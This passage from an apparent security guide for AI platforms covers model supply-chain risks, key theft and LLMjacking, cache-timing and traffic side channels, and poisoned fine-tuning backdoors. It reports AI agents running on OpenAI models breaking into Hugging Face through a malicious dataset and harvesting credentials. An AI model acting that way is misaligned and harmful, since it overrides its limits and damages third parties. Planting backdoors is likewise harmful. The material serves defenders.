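The malicious code was in a script beside the weights, so a scan of the weights alone would have missed it. An intake process that keeps the weights and discards the scripts would have removed it. But the instructions on the page were to run the script on one's own computer, where a provider's intake process offers no protection, so the customer must handle that risk. The customer's developers should get models from an internal registry, and one person should check the publisher's account before a model is added.

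An attacker can also take over a genuine name. If a developer deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the same name, every program that fetches the model by name will receive the new owner's file. Hubs can prevent this by never reissuing names. Providers and customers can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of the file or by requesting it by its hash, so that the download fails if the file has been replaced.

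### What signatures and bills of materials prove

A provider can use a hash to check that a file hasn't changed since the provider first recorded the hash. To check who made the file, the provider also needs the publisher to sign it.

The publisher hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, then recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. An attacker who changes a file also changes its hash, and can't sign a new list without the private key. The list must include the scripts and settings as well as the weights, or someone could swap a script without invalidating the signature.

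A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these files. The people behind "Open-OSS" could have signed their repository too, and the signature would have been valid. The provider therefore has to specify in advance whose signature it expects, in this case OpenAI's, and reject all others. Even then, the signature doesn't show how the model behaves, because a publisher may unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

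Converting a model changes its bytes, so the publisher's signature no longer matches the file. The provider should check the publisher's signature when it fetches the model, sign the converted version itself, and record the hashes of the original and converted files together. A customer can ask for that record to verify that the model on offer is the one the publisher released. Without it, the customer has to trust the provider's claim.

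An AI bill of materials extends the record to everything that went into a model. For the support service in the earlier examples, it would list the base model and its hash, the version of the ten thousand conversations, the training program and its libraries, the adapter, and the licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, have fields for models and datasets. If a hub withdraws a base model as malicious, the provider can search its lists and find the affected services within minutes, without engineers having to ask around.

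The list is limited by what its author knew, and the provider will often have to write "unknown" for the base model's training data. Even a complete list does not show that any item on it is safe. The provider should prepare the list for models it imports or trains, and the customer should supply the entries for data it uploads.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Datasets also need to be checked when they enter the platform. Platforms open uploaded datasets automatically, for example to validate the format or show a preview, so their internal machines routinely read files from unknown users. In July 2026, the agents running on OpenAI's models used this automatic processing to get into Hugging Face.

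Hugging Face first described the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. According to that account, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the dataset-processing software, which let the agents run code on a processing worker. The agents then gained control of the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

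The company followed up on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. One of the two weaknesses exposed the worker's own files, including secrets and access tokens, and the other let the agents run code. The agents then reached the cloud's metadata, the internal network and the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code.

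OpenAI's first account mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that this didn't match Hugging Face's account of a malicious dataset. The two accounts may describe different stages of the breach, since Hugging Face also reports stolen credentials, but only after the entry through the dataset.

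The damage to customers appears to have been small. The agents read operational records of search queries and five customer datasets, which seem from their names to have contained challenges and solutions for tests of hacking skills. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and its checks of container images and published packages found no problems. The company reported these findings itself, and its timeline covers only the actions it could recover. But it recovered many of them from the agents' own logs, which are better evidence than most victims of a break-in have.

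The repairs went well beyond the two weaknesses:

- Hugging Face closed the paths in the dataset software and rebuilt the compromised nodes. SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from a security training company, puts the rebuilding at roughly a third of the infrastructure.
- It replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters.
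- It changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had cost it time.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential replacement and immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. With immutable infrastructure, engineers replace servers from a known image and never repair them in place.

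The agents' route resembled the one Wiz's researchers took in 2024 with an uploaded model file. Hugging Face closed that path, but two years later a different service that also opened strangers' files gave access to credentials again. A provider that fixes one program that opens uploads should list every other one, including those for previews, search and format checks. Each should run in a sandbox, with no secrets in its environment and no route to the metadata service. With those restrictions, the agents might still have run code on the worker but would have found little to steal there.

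*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent's speed "makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human intruder could have used the same weaknesses but would have tried fewer paths over a weekend.

The investigation also showed that safety filters may make a hosted model unusable in an emergency. Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. It now advises defenders to have such a model ready. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

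### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A dataset can do harm without running any code. An attacker who contributes training examples can teach the model a backdoor, which is a bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The intake steps for files don't prevent this, because each example is ordinary text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, while 100 were not. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. The study trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the poisoned documents taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked even in the largest models, which had read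 over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service, so using a hosted service doesn't by itself prevent the attack. The figure of 250 comes from pretraining with one rather simple backdoor, so it doesn't establish a safety limit for fine-tuning.

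This result determines which dataset checks are worth the effort. Reading a random sample works for small datasets but soon becomes impractical. If a share *p* of the examples is poisoned, a reviewer has to read about 3/*p* of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned | Share | Examples to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 2.5% | about 120 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | about 1,200 |
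| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | about 12,000 |

One person could read 120 of the ten thousand support conversations in about a day. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned example, which is likely if the answer is gibberish but much less likely if it politely recommends the wrong product.

Limiting how many conversations each contributor can supply avoids this difficulty. If the customer accepts at most 20 from each outside person, an attacker who needs 250 must pose as 13 people. Preventing outsiders from writing both sides of a conversation should help even more. In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wrote both the question with the trigger and the harmful answer. Someone who writes to a support desk controls only the question, because staff write the reply. The customer should therefore train the model only on replies its own staff wrote and leave out conversations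 where staff pasted in outside text, although an insider could still write both the question and the reply.

The provider can search the dataset for unusual phrases that recur across many examples, since a fixed trigger has to appear in every poisoned example. The search fails if the trigger is a topic or a writing style. Few trustworthy figures exist for how much such checks catch.

A tester who doesn't know the exact trigger phrase will probably miss a backdoor in the finished model. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, and usually even with a similar phrase. More training on clean data weakened a backdoor in one of their pretraining experiments, but slowly and unevenly. If the customer later discovers poisoned conversations, removing them and repeating the fine-tuning from the original base model is safer than training further on clean data. The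 provider should therefore keep that base model and the exact version of the dataset for as long as the service runs and the contract allows.

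## Protecting keys and stopping the resale of stolen model access

An attacker can use a stolen API key within minutes, whereas poisoning a model takes hundreds of convincing examples and a wait until somebody trains on them. Platforms that host AI applications store thousands of API keys, most of which belong to customers.

### Why AI platforms hold so many keys

An application that summarises contracts needs keys to access a language model, a database and perhaps a payment service. Developers usually supply these keys as environment variables. The hosting platform has to store the variables so that it can restart the application when a node fails, and it has to pass them to the application in readable form. An intruder who gets into the platform's control plane or build system may therefore obtain keys to services that the platform doesn't run.

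Model gateways concentrate the keys further. A model gateway, such as the open-source program LiteLLM, passes requests from a company's own software to several model providers, and is separate from the gateway at the entrance to a provider's platform. According to the security company Brandefense, a working LiteLLM gateway holds API keys for every model provider its operator uses, its database connection details, and possibly keys for other services. Anyone who can run code in the gateway's process can read them all. If the gateway runs on a hosting platform, that platform has them too.

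A thief can use a stolen model key to run computation immediately, whereas stolen customer records must first be sold or used to blackmail the victim. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers do not cap account usage, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and bill at the end of a cycle. The victim may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

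### How LLMjacking works as a business

The security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* defines it as gaining illegal access to a language model, most often with stolen credentials, so that the victim pays for the usage. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant has begun to see a division of labour between the people who break in and those who sell the access.

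Thieves find keys in public code, buy developers' passwords, or plant malicious packages that collect keys from every machine that installs them. Some don't need a key because they find endpoints that don't require one. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login at the web-server level. Some of the others may check for a key after the web server accepts the request.

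Most stolen cloud keys can't call a model, so thieves test them automatically to find those that can. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes how this works on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. The thieves' software identifies the key's owner, lists the available models, then sends a small request to see whether one responds. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that attackers check whether the victim logs model calls, and start running up charges if it doesn't.

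Sellers of stolen access load working keys into a proxy, a program that forwards each buyer's request using a victim's key. Mandiant calls these proxies "LLM Mixers", while Unit 42 calls them "transfer stations" and finds that many run on the same few open-source programs. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that one such service, silver.inc, offered access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day, in the campaign that supplied silver.inc. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs.

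Many buyers are ordinary developers who want cheap access or live where the official service isn't available. Others are criminals, or AI developers who collect a model's answers to train their own. One resale service, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users when a configuration error exposed its records, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Buyers also take a risk, because the seller can read their prompts and may substitute a weaker model.

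Some of the access on sale comes from free credits rather than stolen keys. Okta also found a seller that claimed to use start-up credits, which providers give to young companies. Fraudsters register fake accounts in bulk and pool the credits. The provider bears that loss, and controls on customers' keys don't prevent it.

### The wave of October 2026

Breaking into a hosting platform gives a thief many customers' keys at once. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Wiz researchers Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and they added three more by 3 November. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported a thirteenth, WorkOS, a day later.

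The causes that the first twelve had given by then were brief:

| Stated cause | Firms |
|---|---|
| Access to credentials | Fireworks AI, Zeabur, Lightning AI |
| Privilege escalation in the build system (preliminary) | Railway |
| A third-party vendor | Warp |
| A "legacy system" | OpenCode |
| None listed by Wiz | Andromeda, CommandCode, Northflank, NVIDIA's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack |

Only Zeabur had published a full account, and it is shutting down because of the breach. "Access to credentials" also doesn't explain how the intruders got the first credential, which is the main open question. Reports of damage to customers are mostly social media anecdotes, including an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored on Railway.

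The targets are the best evidence that one group carried out all these attacks. The intruders sought stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models, at a dozen similar firms within about a month. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents, and Andromeda called its breach part of an industry-wide attack.

However, Read and McCarthy found no vulnerability or supplier linking the breaches, and the stated causes differ. The resale market also gives many unconnected groups a reason to steal the same thing, and AI agents let each group work faster. Muncaster notes that Google sees a "diverse set" of criminal groups in this trade.

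The technical evidence is too thin to show whether this is one campaign or several groups with the same customers, though several groups seem at least as likely. Wiz saw a small program written in the language Go testing stolen keys, and Unit 42 also lists a Go program among its signs of attack, but thousands of harmless programs identify themselves the same way. The firms could narrow this down by publishing the network addresses and tools they found.

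A platform doesn't need the answer before it acts, because its customers' keys were the target either way.

### One stolen key, followed for five days

Read and McCarthy traced two companies' keys after a breach at an unnamed vendor. Both keys had previously been used heavily from that vendor's machines.

Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each of the two keys with a single request from a home internet address, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. The request failed with Claude Fable 5.1 and then succeeded with Claude Opus 5.5. For the next few days, the keys received only 14 to 120 calls a day from the same small program. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, so a single job was probably checking that both still worked.

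On the fourth day, dozens of addresses sent one request to each of many models through one of the keys, and every model worked except Fable. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage quotas, and heavy traffic began 22 seconds after that.

The intruder made about 800,000 calls over thirty hours before someone dealt with the key. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Opus models. The provider throttled (rejected for exceeding a limit) only about 6%, because the key's permissions allowed global routing, which spreads requests over many regions.

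This is one well-documented case that Wiz chose as an example, so its timing may not be typical. Unit 42 has handled cases in which a transfer station was using exposed credentials within minutes. Sugue reports another case with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, more than twice the rate in the Wiz case.

### What the thirty hours cost

Read and McCarthy give no bill, but one can estimate it from token prices and a guess at the length of a call. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The estimate uses these rates for every Opus model. If newer Opus models cost more or less, the uncapped totals change in proportion.

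A coding agent resends much of its earlier work with each request, so suppose that the average call has 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no discount for repeated text:

cost of one Opus call = (20,000 × $5 + 1,000 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $0.125

Of the 720,000 successful calls, 540,000 went to Opus and would have cost $67,500. If each of the other 180,000 cost a fifth as much as an Opus call, they would add $4,500, for a total of $72,000, or $2,400 an hour. If the calls were short chats of 2,000 tokens in and 500 out, the total would be about $13,000. The higher figure is plausible, because Muncaster reports charges above $100,000 in a single day at some of Mandiant's clients.

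The same thirty hours look different if the customer had restricted the key:

| Restriction on the key | Long calls | Short calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | $72,000 | $13,000 |
| Hard cap of $500 a day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One small model only | $18,000 | $3,200 |
| One Opus model only | $90,000 | $16,200 |
| One region, at most 50 calls a minute | $9,000 | $1,600 |

The loss in the cap row holds if the thirty hours fall on two calendar days and the provider counts usage instantly. If the count lags by an hour, the thief can spend another $2,400 each day on long calls, raising the loss to $5,800.

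Restricting the key to one model helps only if that model is cheap or has its own quota. Otherwise, a thief with a key for a single Opus model can send all 720,000 calls there, which raises the bill. The benefit of restricting the key to one region also depends on the quota. The thief averaged 400 successful calls a minute, and the table is based on the assumption that one region would have allowed an eighth of that. A customer with a large quota in its home region would gain much less, and should ask the provider to lower the quota to slightly above the customer's own usage in its busiest hour.

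### Eight controls on keys and spending

Most of the controls that would have helped are already in SP 800-53. The table matches each control to its closest SP 800-53 equivalent and lists the additions needed for metered models.

| Control | Whose task | Closest in SP 800-53 | Added for metered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | Provider offers it, customer adopts it | IA-9 | Nothing |
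| Short lifetimes | Both | IA-5 | Nothing |
| Narrow scopes | Both | AC-6 | A permission for each model |
| Network restriction | Both | SC-7 | Nothing |
| Separate secret storage | Whoever stores the key | IA-5(6) | Spending power counts as sensitivity |
| Hard spending limits | Provider builds them, customer sets them | None | The whole control |
| Alerts on new models or regions | Both | SI-4, AC-2(12) | What counts as unusual |
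| Rehearsed revocation | Both | IR-3 | A cost for each hour of delay |

**Workload identity** removes the need to store a key. The platform signs a statement identifying the running application, which the application sends to the model provider. The provider checks the signature and issues a temporary credential. An intruder who copies the environment variables gets nothing that works elsewhere. An intruder who can run code inside the application can still request credentials, but needs continued access to renew them. IA-9, the NIST control for authenticating services, is outside the moderate baseline, so not every provider will offer workload identity.

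The customer now has to trust whoever vouches for the application. In October 2026, intruders obtained credentials from an Amazon cloud account associated with Qubole, a data-processing vendor. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how customers had set up roles in their own cloud accounts that trusted Qubole's account. The intruders took on those roles and read the customers' files and secrets, although no customer had leaked a key. Customers should therefore give each vendor's role as few permissions as possible and delete it when they stop using the vendor.

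**Short lifetimes** limit how long a copied credential works. In the Wiz case, a key that expired after a day would have worked when the thief first tested it, but not when the heavy use began. Thieves can adapt by using a key immediately, but a credential that lasts an hour would still have limited the loss to about $2,400 on the long-call estimate.

Each application should have its own key, which can only call the models that application uses. The key shouldn't be able to create other keys, switch on new models or raise quotas. Sugue reports that intruders activated language models in the cloud accounts of several Mandiant clients that had never used them there. An organisation can block the model service entirely in accounts that don't need it. The few people who can change limits need phishing-resistant logins, because Unit 42 has seen attackers use accounts like theirs to remove billing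 limits and turn off alerts.

**Network restriction** makes a key valid only from listed addresses. It would have stopped every call in the Wiz case that came from a home connection. It is harder to use on hosting platforms, where a customer's application may share its outbound address with other customers' applications or change address without warning. The platform can fix this by giving each customer its own fixed address. Even then, the restriction does not stop an intruder who works from inside the customer's container.

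**Separate secret storage** keeps the keys that have to exist out of the general settings database. The store releases one secret to one program and records each release. A hosting platform should also prevent its build system from reading the secrets of running applications, because Railway thinks its intruders started in its build system. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports that intruders read production secrets even though Amazon's cloud refused some of their requests. The store therefore needs its own limits and alerts, and a security team that sees a series of refused requests shouldn't assume that the intruder got nothing.

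IA-5(6) requires organisations to protect a key according to the sensitivity of the information it gives access to. A model key may give access to no stored information and still leave its owner with a $72,000 bill, so organisations have to rate it by how much someone could spend with it.

**Hard spending limits** are the one control without a real counterpart. SC-6 allocates computing resources and AICM's AIS-08 covers quotas, but limiting the number of requests doesn't cap spending, because prices vary so much between requests. In the estimate above, a long Opus call costs nearly thirty times as much as a short call to a small model. The limit also has to reject requests once it is reached. Many budget settings only send an email, which may go unread for a day if it arrives on a weekend.

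A cap on the whole account stops the customer's own service along with the thief, so some customers will refuse one. Caps on each key reduce the problem, since one stolen key then affects only one application. But Sugue describes an attacker who created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the bill grow, and caps on individual keys wouldn't have stopped them. A customer needs both, with the account cap set high enough that only extreme usage would reach it.

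**Alerts on new models or regions** would have helped most before the thief's usage surged. The thief made only 14 to 120 calls a day on a heavily used key, so an alert on volume would not have fired until the surge. An alert on the first call from an unfamiliar network could have fired within half an hour of the theft. Requests for models the application never uses, calls in a new region and sudden queries about quotas are similar signs. On Bedrock, McCloskey advises monitoring both `InvokeModel` and `Converse`, the commands that thieves use to test a key.

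All this requires a log of model calls, which many customers don't turn on. The log should record the key, model, region, IP address and token count. It can omit the prompts. If prompts containing contracts are logged, the customer has another copy of those contracts to protect.

**Rehearsed revocation** shortens the last stage. The thief in the Wiz case had a working key for about five days. Customers often hesitate to cancel a key because they don't know what will stop working. They should keep a list of each key's owner, permissions and users, including vendors that hold a copy, and replace one production key every few months, timing how long it takes. The rehearsal should include a search for new accounts and keys, because an intruder may have created some before the stolen key was cancelled. A hosting platform has a harder task because it can't cancel keys that other companies issued.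 It has to be able to tell every customer quickly which of their secrets the intruders could have read.

### Attacks on model gateways

A model gateway can put several of these controls in one place. The gateway keeps the real keys and gives the company's programs virtual keys that work only at the gateway. Administrators can limit each program's usage, view usage across all programs, and cancel one virtual key without affecting the others. Unit 42 recommends a gateway for this reason, though its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells one.

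The drawback is that an intruder needs to break into only one program. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes how attackers exploited exposed LiteLLM gateways, stole credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. Gurucul's summary of the research, also titled *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026), adds attacks on RAGFlow, a tool for answering questions from a company's documents, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows, and lists three vulnerabilities: CVE-2026-42271, CVE-2026-48710 and CVE-2026-49869.

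Patching those flaws prevents intruders from using them again, but it doesn't remove an intruder who has already set up lasting access or disable the copied keys. After a break-in, the operator should rebuild the gateway from a clean image and replace every key it held. Before any break-in, the operator should keep the gateway and its administration page off the public internet, and use workload identity for each model provider that supports it.

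The gateway's spending caps apply to virtual keys. A thief with the real keys can bypass those caps by sending requests straight to the model providers, so the customer also has to set limits with the providers.

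## Limiting what one customer can learn about another on a shared model server

Model servers save money by letting different customers' requests share work. This sharing affects response times, token counts and sometimes the answers, so one customer can learn about another without stealing a key or breaking out of a container. The provider has to put most of the defences in place because it decides what its servers share, but customers can test some of them from outside.

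### What a model server shares

A language model first reads the whole prompt and computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value (unrelated to API keys). It then writes the answer one token at a time, using these numbers at each step. The server keeps them in accelerator memory as the key-value cache.

The server processes requests in batches to keep the accelerator busy. *TurboSpec* (2024) describes the usual method, continuous batching, in which the server removes finished requests and admits new ones after every step.

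The server can also reuse keys and values from recent prompts, which is called prompt caching. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server takes the keys and values for the shared opening from the cache and computes only the rest. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, matches prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), and providers describe keeping entries for between five minutes and 24 hours. Customers also pay less for cached input. OpenAI's discount was 90% for its GPT-5 models, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026).

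Batching rarely leaks content, because in an ordinary model the answer to one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch, but some designs are exceptions. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If the experts pick their tokens from the whole batch, one customer's tokens can displace another's and change the answer the other customer gets. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) used this effect to recover prompts, but only under that type of routing. *Quantamination* (2026) concerns a similar leak through dynamic quantization, in which the server rounds numbers using a scale it calculates at run time. A provider can avoid both problems by choosing experts and scales separately for each request.

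Prompt caching is the bigger concern because many providers use it. The first token arrives sooner when a prompt is cached, and anyone can measure the difference.

### The cache-timing test

A tester with two accounts can find out whether a provider shares its cache between them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed the test:

1. The first account, playing the victim, sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which counts as one token. Nobody else will have sent it.
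2. The second account, playing the attacker, sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. It asks for a one-token answer and records the response time. This is an attempted hit.
3. The attacker's account sends a new random prompt of the same length and records the time. This is a certain miss.
4. The tester repeats this in random order until there are 250 times in each set.

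The null hypothesis is that the provider stores nothing about the victim's prompt that affects the attacker's response times. If that is true, both sets of times come from the same distribution. The tester checks this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible time *t*, the tester takes the share of attempted hits faster than *t* and subtracts the share of misses faster than *t*. The largest difference is called *D*. With *n* times in each set, the probability of a gap at least that large without any caching is roughly

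p ≈ e^(−n × D²)

Gu, Li and colleagues reported caching only if *p* was below 10⁻⁸, and they used an even lower threshold when they ran several tests on one service. This made them very unlikely to report caching where there was none.

Their published measurements can serve as an example. They sent one prompt 25 times in a row to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Nineteen responses took between 76 and 280 milliseconds, and six took between 32 and 39. Suppose that a tester's attempted hits behave like this series, and that the misses all resemble the slow responses. At 50 milliseconds, 24% of the attempted hits have arrived and none of the misses, so *D* is 0.24. With 250 times in each set, *p* is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Most researchers would accept that as proof, but it doesn't meet the threshold. Solving the formula for *n* gives the sample size needed, 18.4 /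 D²:

| Largest gap *D* | Times needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (every attempted hit is faster than every miss) | 19 |
| 0.5 | 74 |
| 0.24 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 1,843 |

A tester should collect more than this, because *D* varies by chance from one sample to the next.

The embedding model probably ran on several servers with separate caches, which would explain why only some of the repeats were fast. The audit did not detect sharing between organisations when the victim had sent the prompt once (*p* = 0.41), but clearly detected it when the victim had sent the prompt 25 times (*p* = 10⁻¹⁹). Replicate's *p*-value was 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰, the lowest that 250 pairs can produce, which means every attempted hit was faster than every miss.

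If the two accounts belong to different organisations, a positive result means that an outsider can check whether someone has recently sent a prompt that begins with a text the outsider already has. For example, a competitor with a leaked copy of a company's instructions to its chatbot could confirm that the instructions are in use. The check doesn't identify the sender or reveal text the outsider doesn't already have. Gu, Li and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token and failed, partly because each guess enters the cache and spoils later measurements.

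A timing test that finds no caching is weaker evidence than one that does. DeepSeek cached prompts, but its response times didn't show it, and the researchers knew only because its API reports how many input tokens came from the cache. A tester should check that count first. If it is above zero for a random prompt that only the other account has sent, the accounts share a cache, and no statistical test is needed.

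### What the audits found

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so only for its embedding model. GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. After Gu, Li and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

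Fahey ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called them directly, but did find it at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a public model gateway. Of the requests that should have missed the cache, all were reported as cached at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests with its own credentials, so the provider sees them as a single organisation. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

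The gateways recommended for protecting keys can therefore undo the separation of caches. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways exposed cache reads between customers, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, they found such reads for 12 of 28 popular proprietary models. On another production route, they recovered eight unknown words in sequence, each from only four options. That controlled experiment took 258 requests, and it shows that extraction is possible but doesn't establish that it is practical.

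A large gateway can't easily give each customer a separate cache on its own. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let its customers create more organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more than 100 customers has to make some of them share. A gateway customer with confidential prompts should use its own provider keys or call the provider directly.

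Documentation doesn't always settle where the boundary between caches lies. According to Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page, caches for Claude models are unique to one project, but Sun, Cai and colleagues put the boundary at the organisation. A company that separates its departments by project can run the two-account test to check whether their caches are separate too.

### Why delaying cached answers doesn't work

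Gu, Li and colleagues suggested that a provider could keep one shared cache but delay cached answers so that they take as long as uncached ones. The provider would still save computing time, but customers would no longer get faster answers.

Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that an attacker can still detect a cache hit by timing other requests. A server works through its queue in steps, each with a limited number of tokens. When a cache hit reduces the work for one request, every request behind it moves forward. An attacker can send a probe with a few tiny requests before and after it, then measure when the tiny requests finish instead of timing the probe itself. On an otherwise idle server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

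The method also worked with other customers' traffic on the server. Sun and Xiao measured an attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. At up to half the server's capacity, one probe gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, largely because the busy server had already deleted the victim's entry. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) likewise finds that the strength of timing leaks depends on load, hardware, model size and the length of the shared text. Sun and Xiao tested only their own servers, so the risk at any given commercial provider is unknown.

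Adding random delays can make responses much slower. To bring the advantage down to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to delay each response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the attack.

The remaining option is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM accepts a salt, a value that it mixes into the cache's index so that identical text from two customers no longer matches. The provider should derive the salt from the authenticated account, because a customer who could choose the salt could copy someone else's.

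Gu, Li and colleagues expected separating users' caches to cost little, since different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. But coding agents now begin each request with thousands of tokens of public instructions that are identical for every user. For this traffic, Sun, Cai and colleagues estimate that full separation costs 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. They estimate that the extra cost is 1.7% to 2.5% if the provider shares only the public opening and separates everything after it. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, similarly estimates that this kind of split retains 93% of the cache's benefit. Both sets of estimates come from models of traffic, not from a running service.

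The split is better for agent traffic. It still reveals that someone uses a particular public agent, but this is hardly sensitive information. The provider must limit sharing to fixed templates it has checked and treat everything else as private, including documents and tool results.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who isn't a customer can learn the topic of a conversation by watching network traffic. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. An internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can record the size and timing of every message.

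In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested what an observer could do with that record. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

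For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a combined measure of how many target conversations it found and how few false alarms it raised. Packet sizes helped the classifiers most. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). Two of the three Gemini models sent about 55 tokens at a time, which may partly explain why the classifiers did worse on Gemini.

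McDonald and Bar Or's more alarming projection, for a case where only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, calls for some caution. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. But for three OpenAI models, the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real targets) drops from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would produce that drop. A test of that size can't establish 100% precision for such a rare topic, and the true figure could be below 2%. The researchers also advise reading these projections conservatively.

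The study measured three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | Classifier's score before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Five tokens grouped per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in bursts |
| Fake messages sent at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

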